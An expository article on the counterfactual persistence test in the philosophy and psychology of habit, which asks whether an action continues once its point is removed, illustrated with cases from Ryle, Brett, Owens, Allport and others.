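# The counterfactual persistence test for telling habit from motive

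## Habit, motive and how the test works

The counterfactual persistence test is a way to tell whether someone does something for a reason or out of habit. The tester removes whatever gave the action its point, or works out what would happen without it, to see whether the agent would still act. Philosophers have argued over what such persistence shows, psychologists have based experiments with animals and people on the test, and researchers have begun to try similar tests on trained AI systems.

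Nathan Brett (1981), in *Human Habits*, recalls a night-watchman who used to check Brett's office on his rounds. The man would say "Hello" and then switch off the light, leaving Brett in the dark. Brett attributes this to sheer force of habit, and adds that the watchman too would have thought it silly "had he realized". William Hornett (2023), in *The Force of Habit*, retells the story to show how readily people explain actions by appealing to habit.

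Brett does not say why lights are switched off on a night round, but presumably it is to avoid wasting light on empty rooms. The watchman switched off the light even though a philosopher was at the desk and the light was not being wasted.

### The terms

A *motive* is the aim or value an agent acts for, and it makes the action make sense to the agent. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) contrasts a man answering a letter from a motive with a man filling his pipe from inveterate habit. Ryle took both motives and habits to be dispositions, which are standing tendencies like the brittleness of glass. To ask whether someone acted from habit or from kindliness is therefore to ask which of two tendencies explains the act. On this view, motive and habit can be rival explanations of the same movement, such as reaching for a light switch, which looks much the same either way.

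A *habit* is a disposition, acquired by repetition, to do a certain thing in a certain kind of situation. Christos Douskos's *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts* (2018) gives three necessary conditions for a habit, but not a full definition. A person has the habit of doing *a* in circumstances *c* only if the person tends to do *a* in *c*, has done *a* in *c* often enough before, and has the tendency because of those earlier performances. Douskos does not say how many repetitions are enough. The third condition separates a habit from a mere regularity. A watchman who switched off the lights every night for twenty years because he thought each time about waste might leave the same record as one who had stopped thinking about it in his first month.

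Many writers add that a habitual act must be automatic. Bill Pollard (2006), in *Explaining Actions With Habits*, describes habits as patterns of behaviour that people regularly perform in characteristic circumstances and that have become automatic through repetition. His examples are putting the kettle on in the morning, driving straight past a turning one meant to take, and biting one's nails. Douskos and Hornett both deny that a habitual act has to bypass deliberation. The persistence test does not require resolving this disagreement, because it concerns what the action depends on rather than how much thinking preceded it.

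A *cue* is a feature of the situation that sets off a habit, such as a place, a time or a preceding action. In *The Significance of Habit*, Steve Matthews (2017) gives the example of Smith, who always brushes his teeth after a meal. The meal triggers the brushing but is not part of it. The watchman's cue was presumably some combination of the office door, the lit room and the stage he had reached in his round. Cues can also come from the agent. Douskos counts a person's current objective, or an activity already under way, among the circumstances that can set off a habit. For example, heading home from work sets John on his usual route.

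The *point* of an action is whatever the agent cares about that the action would achieve or respect in the actual circumstances. Putting the kettle on has a point when somebody wants tea and the power is working. In a power cut it has no point, even if they want tea just as much. So a motive can remain when a particular action no longer has a point. The watchman, for example, may have cared as much about waste on the nights when Brett was working late as on any other night.

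A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if things had been different, such as "if I had left earlier, I would have caught the train". The relevant one here is that the watchman would still have switched off the light if the office had been occupied.

### The steps

With the watchman as the example, the test goes like this:

1. *Name the supposed reason.* He switches off lights so as not to waste them on empty rooms.
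2. *Find the circumstances on which that reason depends.* The room has to be empty.
3. *Change those circumstances and leave the cues alone.* Put someone at the desk. Keep the door, the switch, the hour and the round as they were.
4. *Make sure the agent knows.* The watchman looked in and said hello, so he had presumably noticed Brett.
5. *See whether the action continues.* It did.

The first step must state the reason exactly enough to show which change would defeat it. Suppose the reason were simply "to save electricity". A dark office uses no power even with Brett sitting in it, so the watchman would still have that reason to act when Brett is there.

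There are also two ways to defeat a reason. One can break the link between the action and its result, or keep the link and make the result unwanted. Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes *The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes* follow the psychologist Anthony Dickinson in defining a goal-directed process as one that involves representations of both the action's outcome and that outcome's current value. If such a process controls an action, either change should stop it. A habitual process, by contrast, depends on a connection between a stimulus and a response that past rewards have strengthened, and neither change directly affects that connection.

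Butterfill's own everyday case is of the second sort. You want to get fitter, so you exercise as soon as the alarm clock rings and then give yourself a little reward, and after a while you no longer need to remember to do it. Then a new partner moves in who gets up later and whom the exercise would disturb. You value the relationship over the workout and clearly intend to keep still, but one morning you are dismayed to find yourself exercising vigorously. The exercise would still make you fitter, but Butterfill stipulates that your *sole* concern is now to let your partner sleep, which makes the story a persistence test. Without that stipulation, you would still have your old reason to exercise, along with a stronger reason not to, and carrying on might simply be selfish.

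Leaving the cues alone is hard. If Brett had taped a notice over the switch and the watchman had then left the light on, this could mean that the watchman cared about waste, or only that the notice had interrupted his routine. It is also not always possible to separate the cue from the point. A habit is partly defined by its circumstances, so the watchman might have acquired a habit of switching off lights *in empty rooms*. Emptiness would then be both the cue and what gave the action its point. A person at the desk would remove both, and this watchman would leave the light on just as a thoughtful one would.

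The requirement that the agent know is awkward in another way. A watchman who failed to see Brett and switched off the light would be acting sensibly given what he believed, so his carrying on would not be evidence of habit. But a person can also know something without having it in mind. In the Cognition and Culture post *Are routine actions rational?*, Dan Sperber imagines a man who takes the last beer from his fridge one evening, realises that there is none left, and decides to buy more the next day. In the morning he wants a beer and opens the fridge. He still believes the beer is gone and would say so at once if asked, but the belief is not active when he goes to the fridge, so it does nothing to hold the routine back.

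Sperber thinks that an active belief that things had changed would probably have held the habit back, which makes the test hard to run. If the agent does not know of the change, persistence is uninformative. If the tester reminds the agent at the moment of acting, the reminder may suppress the habit being tested. The informative cases are mostly those in which the agent knows of the change and would say so if asked, but does not use that knowledge when acting. Brett's watchman, who greeted the man in the chair and a moment later acted as if the chair were empty, seems to be such a case.

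If the action stops, as when the watchman leaves the light on because someone is using it, that is evidence for the named motive. A single trial is far from conclusive, though. Douskos points out that a habit, like other dispositions, does not show itself every time the circumstances arise, so the watchman could have a fairly strong habit and still leave the light on for Brett one night. A run of nights on which the light stayed on whenever Brett was in, and went off whenever he was out, would be much stronger evidence.

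If the action continues, it did not depend on the reason under test, at least on that occasion. This points to habit, or to a reason nobody has considered yet. The watchman may have had orders to darken every office by eleven, or he may have wanted Brett to go home. Wendy Wood, Asaf Mazar and David Neal (2021) observe that ruling out one goal leaves others possible, and that a determined theorist can always think of another. Brett's remark that the watchman would have found his own action silly is evidence against a hidden goal, because a man quietly trying to get Brett out of the building would not find it silly. The remark is only Brett's opinion, but it suggests a useful addition to the test, which is to find out how the action seems to the agent once he notices it. Butterfill's exerciser is dismayed, as one would expect after a *slip*, which is doing the usual thing when one meant to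 do something else.

William James, whom Hornett quotes, gives two examples of slips: winding one's watch on taking off one's waistcoat in the daytime, and taking out one's latchkey on a friend's doorstep. Habits do not usually embarrass people like this. Lars Hertzberg notes in *Acting Automatically* (2023) that "automatically" can explain both how someone performs well without paying attention and why a performance misfires. The watchman's habit plausibly did both. It served him well in every empty office, where it was indistinguishable from good sense, and became noticeable only in the occupied one.

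### Performing the test and imagining it

In Brett's office the test happened by chance, when circumstances changed and Brett was there to see what the watchman did. Psychologists arrange such changes on purpose. In outcome devaluation, for example, they make the result of a learned action worthless to the agent and watch whether the action continues. Often, though, nobody has seen the relevant change happen. A colleague who arrives in the morning and finds all the offices dark can only ask what the watchman *would* have done if somebody had been working late.

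People also ask themselves this sort of question. Ryle describes a person who judges his own lasting inclinations by "experiments" in which he imagines tasks and opportunities that never arose. Ryle doubted that this judgement would be unbiased, and he generally thought an impartial and discerning spectator was a better judge than the person himself.

An imagined test is only as good as the grounds for the answer. A colleague who has heard three people complain of being left in the dark has some evidence that the watchman would have carried on, while one who merely thinks of night-watchmen as creatures of habit is assuming the conclusion. Imagination does allow a cleaner comparison, since one can stipulate that only the point of the action changed. With a real occupant, a coat, a cough or a desk lamp might also interrupt the watchman's routine.

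Performing the test also requires judgement. Butterfill warns that even in published experiments of this kind, nobody can know what the individual participants intended. A performed test also concerns only the occasion on which it takes place. What the watchman did on Monday, with Brett in the room, bears on Tuesday, when the office was empty, only if he would have done the same on Tuesday had someone been there, which is a further counterfactual.

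### Having a habit and acting from it

The watchman may have a habit of switching off lights and yet not have switched off this particular light from that habit. David Owens (2017) points out in a note in *Habitual agency* that being in the habit of doing something does not imply always doing it out of habit. In Brett's essay, a dentist deliberates about whether to wash his hands between patients. Brett holds that the dentist is not then acting from force of habit, even if he has washed them thousands of times before.

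Monday's result, with Brett sitting in the dark, is good evidence that the watchman has the habit. It is weaker evidence about why he acted on Tuesday, when the office was empty and the action had its usual purpose. He may have thought about the waste that day, or thrift and habit may both have moved him, since, as Owens remarks, habit rarely operates alone. Habit was enough on Monday without the purpose, but the purpose may still have influenced him on Tuesday. The history of the habit doesn't settle the question either, since Owens cites John Stuart Mill's observation that people go on doing from habit many things they first did from some motive.

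Sometimes the second question stays open even when all the facts are known. In an example from Douskos that Hornett discusses, Helen always stays at the same London hotel. She learns that others are cheaper, thinks it over, and goes to her usual place because she has grown fond of it. The fondness comes from the habit, and Douskos concludes that she acts from the habit even though she deliberated. Hornett finds the case plausible but open to the reply that the fondness alone explains her choice and would have had the same effect whatever had produced it. A tester who thought her motive was to save money would find that she kept going there after learning that others were cheaper. That would rule out that motive, but it would not settle whether habit or fondness explains her choice.

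Hornett's example is a mean boss called Clyde, who has a habit of firing someone whenever he is angry. One day he is furious, briefly considers whom to fire, and picks Alex, whom he dislikes most. The habit explains why he fired Alex rather than leaving him alone, and the dislike explains why he fired Alex rather than someone else. Without the dislike, Clyde would still fire somebody, but probably not Alex. A tester who describes the action as "firing an employee" would then record that it continued, while one who describes it as "firing Alex" would record that it stopped.

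Similarly, Brett's presence affected the watchman's greeting but not what he did with the switch. The watchman would hardly have said hello to an empty office, though the greeting may also have been a habit, set off by the sight of a person.

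## What philosophers have taken persistence to show

In the chapter on emotion in *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle holds that whenever it is natural to ask from what motive somebody acted, the person may have had no motive and acted from force of habit. He thinks this explanation is nearly always false, but nobody can rule it out by inspecting the action alone, because people can do almost anything from habit that they can do for a reason.

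### Two dispositions and what they predict

Ryle argues against the idea that a motive is a feeling that sets off an action. On this view, a man who boasts from vanity first feels a pang of vanity, which makes him boast. Ryle objects that nobody could establish such a motive. Even if the man reported a pang just before he spoke, any of the many other things happening at that moment could have been the cause. Yet people do find out one another's motives, and Ryle thinks they do it by something like induction. For Ryle, to say that the man boasted from vanity is to say that he boasted on meeting a stranger and that this fits a general truth about him, that whenever he sees a chance of winning admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them.

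An explanation by habit also rests on a general truth, but a different one. According to Ryle, when people say that someone acts from sheer force of habit, they mean partly that he always does this in similar circumstances, whether or not he is attending to it. He takes no care over it and does not try to correct or improve it, and afterwards he may not know that he did it. Someone who acts from ambition or a sense of justice is thinking what he is doing, which for Ryle means acting more or less carefully, critically, consistently and purposefully, not keeping up a commentary on the action. Ryle can run upstairs two stairs at a time from habit, and the running is still automatic even if he notices it and studies how he does it.

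Ryle did not think the line between habit and motive was sharp. Kindliness shades into considerateness, then politeness, etiquette and finally drill. He compared the change to the gradual dusk in England rather than nightfall at the equator. So the test should give no clear result for some actions, such as when a host asks every guest about the journey and half cares about the answer.

The persistence test follows from comparing the two general truths. Suppose the boaster tells every new acquaintance about a rowing medal. If vanity explains this, he would do whatever he thought would win admiration, whereas if habit explains it, he would mention the medal whenever he met someone new. At most dinners he would behave the same way in either case, but not when he meets a woman who he knows finds rowing medals ridiculous. He would then keep quiet about the medal or boast of something else if he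 were acting from vanity, but would still mention it if he were acting from habit.

Habit and vanity also lead to different behavior when a man sees a chance of admiration but his usual cue is missing. A vain man asked to write a friend's obituary, for example, might mention a few of his own successes. Ryle insists that motives show themselves in indefinitely many ways, and says that Jane Austen had to put the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* into a thousand situations to show her particular kind of pride. A tester can therefore look for new actions that serve the old aim, as well as old actions that no longer serve it.

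This derivation has a gap. If the man is vain, he does what he thinks will win admiration, but it does not follow that he never mentions the medal for any other reason. To predict his silence, we must also assume that nothing else would lead him to mention it.

Ryle separates motive from habit with a counterfactual about attention, though he did not derive the persistence test himself. He says the ambitious man would not have done what he did if his mind had been elsewhere. When people disagree about a motive, Ryle recommends looking at the rest of the person's conduct. His example is a man who gives up a well-paid post for a humble government job, either from patriotism or to escape military service. Ryle would first ask the man, but doubts he would answer frankly. He would then consider whether the man is generally timid and averse to regimentation, or generally indifferent to money and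 ready to sacrifice anything for the war. Someone applying the persistence test would ask the narrower question of whether the man would have taken the job if it had not exempted him from military service.

Ryle also points out that politeness inclines a man to pass the salt when somebody wants it, but does not explain why he passed it just then. The explanation also requires an event, such as hearing his neighbour ask. Motives, like habits, need something to set them off, so finding a cue for an action is no evidence that the action was habitual.

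### Boasting from vanity once

Ryle's boaster has a standing tendency to boast. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected that a man can boast from vanity just once. In *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, Maria Alvarez (2015) defends this objection against Wilkins, who had pointed out that a law-like statement about what somebody does in certain situations implies nothing about how often he does it. Alvarez answers that the objection does not depend on frequency, because a man may act from vanity on one occasion without being vain, and so without having the tendency at all.

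Alvarez adds two arguments. The first is that people count as generous only if generosity has moved them often enough, so we must be able to say that generosity moved someone on a particular day before we say anything about their character. The second is that people sometimes act out of character, so a trait is good evidence of a motive but does not prove what the motive was on a particular day.

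A. R. White thought Ryle had mistakenly treated a motive as one more item on the list of moods, habits and traits that might explain what a person did. For White, asking for a motive means asking for an explanation that gives the desire or value the person acted to serve. Alvarez adds that such an explanation also attributes a belief that acting in this way would serve the desire or value. Someone who acts from revenge wants to harm a person because of a harm that person did, and believes that this action will do it. Anyone might act on such a desire and belief once and never again.

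If these critics are right, only one of Ryle's two dispositions, the habit, is a standing tendency. The persistence test can still work if it is applied to the occasion rather than to the person's character. Suppose a modest woman boasts once, at a dinner, to impress a man who has been rude about her work. She has no general tendency to boast whenever she could win admiration, but it may still be true that she would have said nothing that evening if she had thought him impossible to impress. Repeating the dinner with other guests would not reveal this, because she does not boast to other guests. The test is also not needed to rule out habit, since she has no history of boasting. It is useful for things a person does repeatedly, where a series of trials shows what usually motivates the person. That is good but not conclusive evidence of what motivated them on a given occasion.

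The habit side also has a difficulty. Ryle wrote as if having a disposition were simply a matter of what would happen in certain conditions. Alvarez reports a consensus that this analysis fails because dispositions can be masked, finked or mimicked. A disposition is masked when something stops it from showing, as when thick packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when dropped. It is finked if the conditions that should bring it out would remove it first. It is mimicked when something that lacks the disposition behaves, for an unrelated reason, as if it had it.

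People can stop despite having a habit, or continue without one, in the same three ways. Someone whose habit is as strong as ever may stop because a companion raises an eyebrow. A man whose wife has left may stop laying two places on the very evening it becomes pointless, because the shock of her leaving also broke the habit. And someone with no habit may carry on because a friend has bet him that he won't.

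### Having a reason and acting because of it

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Donald Davidson emphasised this in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose a woman's doctor has told her to walk more, and she walks to work. She has a medical reason to walk, but she may walk only because she likes the river, or because she always has. Davidson used the term "primary reason" for a favourable attitude towards something together with a belief that the action will promote it. He argued that when someone acts for such a reason, and doesn't merely have it, the reason causes the action. Alvarez notes that Davidson thought even Ryle's analysis depended on primary reasons, since a man who boasts from vanity, even once, wants admiration and believes that boasting will win it.

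An action can depend on a want without the person acting for the sake of it. This complicates the persistence test even if reasons are causes and can be tested for in the ordinary way, by removing one and seeing whether the effect still occurs. *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action* (Kalis and Ometto 2019) discusses the standard example, which comes from Davidson. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. He would have held on without the want, so the test would show that the outcome depended on it, but he did not let go *in order to* be rid of the man. Davidson thought that the want has to produce the action through a course of practical reasoning. Kalis and Ometto observe that this is little help with habits, because the philosophers who want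 to explain habitual behaviour by unconscious reasons say that it lacks conscious deliberation.

Alvarez also distinguishes the reason why someone acted from the reason for which they acted. In *How many kinds of reasons?* (2009), she says that some reasons motivate and guide people, but that reasons also figure in explanations of all kinds, including explanations of inanimate things. Her paper on Ryle applies the distinction to a driver who raises his arm when he notices a turning. Noticing the turning explains why he raised his arm when he did, but his reason for raising it was presumably to signal.

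Like noticing the turning, a habit usually explains an action without being the agent's reason for doing it. Hornett gives the example of Clyde, a boss who fires people when he is angry. Hornett says the habit is a reason why Clyde fires someone, but Clyde does not treat it as a reason for firing anyone. Some writers think a habit can also supply the agent's own reason. When an action continues after its supposed purpose has gone, this counts against that purpose having been the person's reason for acting. It does not by itself show why they acted, since the explanation might be a habit or something else.

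The same reason can go with different motives. In another of Alvarez's examples, someone's reason for giving a patient a lethal overdose is that the patient has a painful chronic condition. The motive may be compassion, or it may be greed, if the killer wants to stop the cost of care from using up an inheritance. Imagining that the state paid for the care would help to decide between them, because only the compassionate killer would still see a point in the overdose. Imagining the patient cured would not help, since the overdose would lose its point either way.

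### Who states the test

Philosophy has no standard statement of the persistence test. Philosophers writing about habit often use examples that fit the test, but usually to argue for something else. Brett's night-watchman, for instance, appears in a note to *Human Habits* that argues against Ryle. Ryle had claimed that people do not call actions done from sheer habit sensible or silly, although it may be silly to form or keep a habit. Brett thought that leaving him in the dark was silly, but that the watchman did not need to give up the habit. Douskos cites Brett's paper and Alvarez's book *Kinds of Reasons* (2010) for the view that a habit is a tendency acquired by repetition, which concerns where a habit comes from rather than what happens when it no longer serves its purpose.

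Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, comes nearer to a persistence test. He remarks that people notice habits when their surroundings are not as usual, and gives the example of reaching for his keys on the way out when they are not on their hook. The example is incomplete as a test because it matters whether he knew the keys were gone. If he didn't, reaching for the hook was sensible.

Pollard's own criterion is automaticity. Hornett quotes *Explaining Actions With Habits* as calling this "the test" of whether something has become a habit. Pollard's later, fuller definition, as Douskos sets it out, requires repetition, automaticity and the power to intervene and stop the action. "Automatic" here means without conscious deliberation and without trying. The power to intervene distinguishes habits from reflexes and explains why people can be blamed for what they do out of habit. Pollard says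 that habit does not excuse a British driver who leaves the ferry at Calais and carries on driving on the left.

An action can be automatic without persisting once it no longer has a point. Ryle's polite man may pass the salt without deliberating, but stop passing it once his neighbour has had enough. A fluent typist does not deliberate about each key either, and most people would call that a skill.

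Not every action from habit seems to be automatic, either. Douskos argues this against Brett, Pollard and most psychologists with an example of two tennis players. John has played every Sunday for years. One Sunday a friend invites him to a birthday party, so he weighs the party against tennis and chooses tennis. He would have done better to go to a museum, but because of his habit he never considers it. Matt, who has no such habit, is invited to play tennis and accepts after weighing all his options. Both men deliberate, so a criterion that excludes deliberation treats them alike, although only John's choice has anything to do with habit.

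Hornett accepts the conclusion but not this argument for it. His love for his partner keeps him from even considering certain cruelties, but if he is a little rude one day, he is not acting out of love. In the same way, a habit can narrow someone's options without the person acting from habit. He prefers the case of Bert, who cannot choose between a café with dull surroundings and one that is cold, gives up, and goes to the diner where he always eats, so that the habit supplies the choice itself. Hornett thinks that falling back on the easy option is still a way of concluding deliberation, even if one might say that Bert has stopped deliberating by then.

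Another of Douskos's examples resembles a persistence test in which the action stops. Sophie, like Helen, always stays at the same London hotel. For a conference, she has decided to book whichever hotel the organiser proposes, and the organiser happens to propose her usual one. Douskos points out that she would have booked a different hotel if the organiser had proposed it, and concludes that her booking merely coincides with her habit.

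Owens gives the argument that relies most on persistence. Chris, who has always worn trunks to swim, arrives at a beach where nearly everyone is naked. He has to choose whether to undress, thinks "I don't go naked in public", and keeps his trunks on. Owens supposes that Chris sees no good in this because, say, he is proud of his body and does not expect to be embarrassed. Even so, he might keep them on. This answers an opponent who might say that, since habit seldom works alone, it moves people only when they also see some good in what they are doing. Habit is therefore what Owens calls "an independent motivational force".

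This is a persistence argument, though Owens does not call it one. It depends on supposing that Chris does not feel shy at all, so it will not persuade a reader who suspects that he must feel at least a little shy. Chris still makes a choice and acts intentionally, even though he sees no point in the choice, and Owens does not conclude that he is behaving like an automaton.

Psychologists, by contrast, state the test outright. *The Role of Habits in Self-Control* (2016) says that researchers standardly find out whether behaviour is habitual or goal-directed by changing the value of its outcome or the connection between the behaviour and the outcome. Some philosophers now start from the psychologists' conception. Kalis and Ometto begin with a definition on which habits are triggered directly by cues and unaffected by short-term changes in a person's goals. They illustrate it with a runner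 who reaches for her shoes at nine in the morning although she seriously injured her knee the day before, and with the story of Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away in perfect formation. They then adopt a wider notion, partly because some habits, such as a basketball player's, adjust continually to what is going on.

### The argument step by step

Suppose, for example, that the runner knows about her knee, and that her usual motive for reaching for the shoes is to go for a run.

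1. Someone who acts from a motive believes that the action serves it, or at least might. (Conceptual.)
2. This morning the runner does not believe that reaching for her shoes might serve the aim of going for a run. (Empirical.)
3. She reaches for them. (Empirical.)
4. So she does not reach for them in order to go for a run. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. She has no other motive for reaching for them. (Empirical.)
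6. She reaches for them because of a tendency to do so at nine o'clock, which she has acquired by doing so on many earlier mornings. (Empirical.)
7. Someone who acts from a tendency of this kind, and from no motive, acts from habit. (Conceptual.)
8. So she reaches for her shoes from habit. (From 4, 5, 6 and 7.)

The first premise is White's and Alvarez's account of motives, and does not require motives to be dispositions. The second premise is weaker than it looks, because the runner knows about her knee but, like Sperber's man at the fridge, may not have it in mind. A critic could say that for a few seconds she forgot she couldn't run and really was setting off for a run. One way to check is to look for the variety that Ryle associated with motives. If she meant to run, she should also do things outside the routine that this particular run would need, such as looking for a waterproof because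 it has started to rain.

Premise 5 fills the gap in the derivation from Ryle, but it is open to Wood and colleagues' objection about other possible goals. She might be reaching for the shoes to put them away, or to lend them to her sister. Premise 6 needs evidence about her past, because persistence alone would not distinguish her habit from a compulsion, or from a promise to her physiotherapist to put on proper shoes every morning.

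Premise 7 gives a sufficient condition for acting from habit, not a necessary one, so Douskos and Hornett, who think people can act from habit after deliberating, could accept it. As with the watchman, the conclusion applies only to the one occasion. Extending it to mornings when her knee was sound would require another empirical premise.

According to *The Role of Habits in Self-Control*, many researchers treat insensitivity to rewards and goals as a defining feature of habit. On that definition, a lack of persistence would be enough to show that an action was not a habit. If the runner left her shoes alone on the morning after the injury, she would have had no habit of reaching for them, even if she had done it without thinking for years.

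The definition also makes a current dispute hard to understand. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, reports that habitual responses often persist in laboratory animals after they have stopped serving valued goals, but that this does not reliably replicate in people in real-world settings. If persistence were part of the definition, we would have to conclude that the people in those studies had no habits. Gardner's report makes better sense as a finding that people's habits may often give way once they stop serving valued goals. Nobody could discover this unless something other than persistence determined what counts as a habit. Douskos's conditions do this by referring to repetition and the tendency it leaves behind. On those conditions, persistence is evidence of habit, and its strength depends on how well premises 5 and 6 are supported.

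## Thought experiments in which the test misleads

The argument about the runner and her shoes depends on several factual premises, and a tester can easily be wrong about one of them. Suppose Martin walks to the newsagent every morning to buy a newspaper for his wife, Ruth. In March Ruth starts reading the news on her phone and stops wanting the paper, but in April Martin is still buying it. A tester who took his motive to be pleasing Ruth would now say he buys it from habit. That may be right, but Martin could do the same for a good reason.

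### Actions that continue for a reason

Martin may not know that Ruth has lost interest in the newspaper. Perhaps he was listening to the radio when she told him and didn't hear, or perhaps she still leafs through the paper out of politeness. If so, he is still buying it to please her. The test therefore needs evidence of what he believes, preferably from something other than the purchase itself. For example, if he has told his daughter that her mother now gets all her news from the phone, that shows he knows Ruth has lost interest.

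Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the tester starts out thinking that habit and the wish to please Ruth are equally likely, and that there are no other candidates. If Martin acts from habit, the chance that he still buys the paper in April is 0.9. If he acts to please Ruth, and knows that she no longer wants it, the chance is 0.1. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of habit once the tester has seen him buy it:

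(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Now suppose that Martin may be unaware of the change, so that the chance of his buying the paper to please Ruth rises to 0.7:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

The tester began with a 0.50 probability of habit and has learned very little. Watching Martin for another week would add little, because if he missed the news on Monday he has probably still missed it on Tuesday. Talking to his daughter would help much more. If Martin instead stops buying the paper, the probability of habit falls to 0.10 on the first set of numbers and to 0.25 on the second. The possibility that he missed the news therefore weakens the evidence from persistence more than the evidence from stopping.

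Martin may also have had a second motive all along. Suppose he does the crossword every day and would go to the shop for that alone. He would keep going after Ruth lost interest. If the paper had dropped its crossword while Ruth still read the paper, he would have kept going for her. A tester who tried each change separately would conclude that neither motive mattered, when either was enough. The tester can avoid this mistake by trying both changes together. Psychologists disagree about how many further motives are possible, but this one is easy to check for.

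Sometimes an action has no single main motive to remove. Owens describes somebody who walks on Monday because the sun is shining and he needs exercise, on Tuesday to take his mind off work, and on Wednesday to get away from a family row. By Friday he has the habit of a daily walk. If a tester picked exercise as the motive and found that he still walked on a day when he had already been to the gym, that would not show much. The tester would need a day on which none of his usual reasons applied.

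A new motive can also replace the old one. Martin might have begun for Ruth's sake and now go because he enjoys talking to the newsagent. Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives generally develop this way. By *functional autonomy* he meant that a motive no longer depends on the earlier one it grew out of, and that the only remaining link between them is historical. In one of his examples, a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living is now a wealthy banker and longs for the sea more than ever. In another, a student takes a subject because it is compulsory, or because the class meets at a convenient hour, and ends up absorbed in it for life. Allport was arguing against Freud and others who traced every adult motive to a few basic instincts.

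Removing the purpose for which somebody first did something may reveal little about why they do it now. The test can be repaired by finding the present motive and removing that instead. Ryle's point that motives show themselves in many different ways helps with finding it. An ex-sailor who loves the sea might buy a boat or take a house by the harbour, neither of which he did as a sailor. If he only still wakes at four for a watch he no longer keeps, that looks like a habit.

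Allport's evidence falls on both sides of this line, which he did not draw himself. He describes a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his standards cost him money. The workman presumably cares about the work. Allport also cites an experiment in which Olson irritated rats' ears by coating them with collodion, a syrupy solution that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still making many cleaning movements. Nothing suggests that they had come to value clean ears. Both cases fit Allport's theory, which required only that the behaviour no longer depend on its origin, but someone using the persistence test wants to tell them apart.

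A treatment programme for cocaine addicts is a real case of the same kind. Edmund Henden (2013) describes it in *Addictive actions*, drawing on Gene Heyman's work. The addicts received counselling on practical matters such as jobs and family relations, and earned vouchers for urine tests that showed no drugs. The vouchers gained value with each week of abstinence and fell back to their lowest value after a failed test. This group stayed off drugs more than two comparison groups did. In the year after the vouchers ended, the drug-free share of the group rose from 60 to almost 80 per cent. So abstinence continued after one of its rewards had gone, and it would be odd to attribute that to mere habit. The addicts may have come to value a job or a family life that drugs would have spoiled. Henden himself uses the result as evidence that many addicts can control themselves when they have reasons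 that seem good enough to them.

The test needs a different correction for promises and policies. Suppose that in January Martin promised the newsagent, whose shop is struggling, that he would buy a paper every day until Christmas. The promise gives him a reason to buy the paper even if nobody reads it. Owens, following David Hume, remarks that keeping a promise may mean doing something that has nothing else to recommend it. The tester should therefore imagine the newsagent releasing Martin from his promise. If Martin would still buy the paper, the promise does not explain why he buys it.

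A *policy*, as Owens uses the word, is an intention to do a certain type of thing in certain circumstances, such as to run every lunchtime. Having one saves the runner from deciding again each day and protects her from the temptation to have lunch instead. On a wet day she might sensibly decide to stay in if she thought it over, but the policy is useful partly because she does not think it over. A tester who saw her set off in the rain, when that run had little to offer, might wrongly conclude that she was running out of habit.

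We can repair the test by removing the reasons for the policy rather than the attractions of one run. In Owens's example, a man runs because he believes it will add five years to his life, and then learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure. Owens thinks it would make no sense for him to carry on as a matter of policy, and compares this to obeying a hypnotic suggestion. Somebody might find new reasons for an old routine, for example because other people have come to rely on it, but Owens would count that as adopting a different policy with the same content. He adds that anyone who has followed a policy for long enough has probably acquired the habit as well, so if the man keeps running, habit becomes a good explanation.

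Compulsion is harder to separate from habit, because a compulsive action also continues after it has lost its point. Henden defines compulsion partly by a persistence counterfactual. A compulsive action belongs to a regular pattern of behaviour, and the person would continue it even if they wanted to refrain, had no desire to do it and judged that there were better reasons not to. A stubborn habit could also meet these conditions, so Henden adds that the person would continue even after sincere efforts to stop that would be enough for a normal person with equally strong urges. The test can be repaired in the same way, by asking the agent to try to stop. Martin could presumably stop buying the paper tomorrow if he put a note on the front door, whereas a compulsive hand-washer may try for weeks and fail.

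### Habits that stop

The opposite mistake is to credit someone with a motive because the action stopped. Suppose Ruth's alarm clock wakes Martin at seven, and he puts on his coat when she puts the kettle on. When she goes to stay with her sister for a month, he buys no papers, which makes it look as if he had been buying them for her. But as with the watchman whose habit was tied to empty rooms, the change removed the cues for the habit along with any reason to buy them for her.

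One repair is to change what Martin knows while keeping his morning routine the same, as happened when Ruth switched to her phone. Another is to keep the point of the action and remove its cues. For example, the couple might be staying with their daughter in an unfamiliar town, where Ruth still wants her paper. If Martin wants to please her, he will ask where the nearest shop is, but if he has only the habit, he may not think of the paper until she complains. This version also helps when the cue and the point are hard to separate, because the tester needs only a new situation in which the action would still be worth doing.

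An agent can also notice a habit starting and override it. Martin might find himself at the front door with his coat on, remember that Ruth does not want the paper, and go back to the kitchen. Somebody who recorded only purchases would count this as evidence for the motive. A better test would also record how far he got and include mornings when he is tired or distracted.

How easily people can override a habit may depend on what sort of habit it is. In the blog post *Two Kinds of Habit?*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2006) contrasts habits that have no pull on a person who stops to reflect with habits that keep their pull. After he got used to a new car with a foot-operated parking brake, he found himself pressing the floor when he parked his old car, which had a hand brake. He also used to chew his nails, but felt no craving to do so when he thought about it. Eating junk food at night under stress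 was different. He would often reflect as he reached for the cookies and then go on anyway, telling himself that it was only one or that it was a special occasion, whereas he felt no need to make excuses for pressing the floor. Schwitzgebel suggests, tentatively, that mere repetition produces the first sort of habit and reward the second, and that the first is easier to override by thinking.

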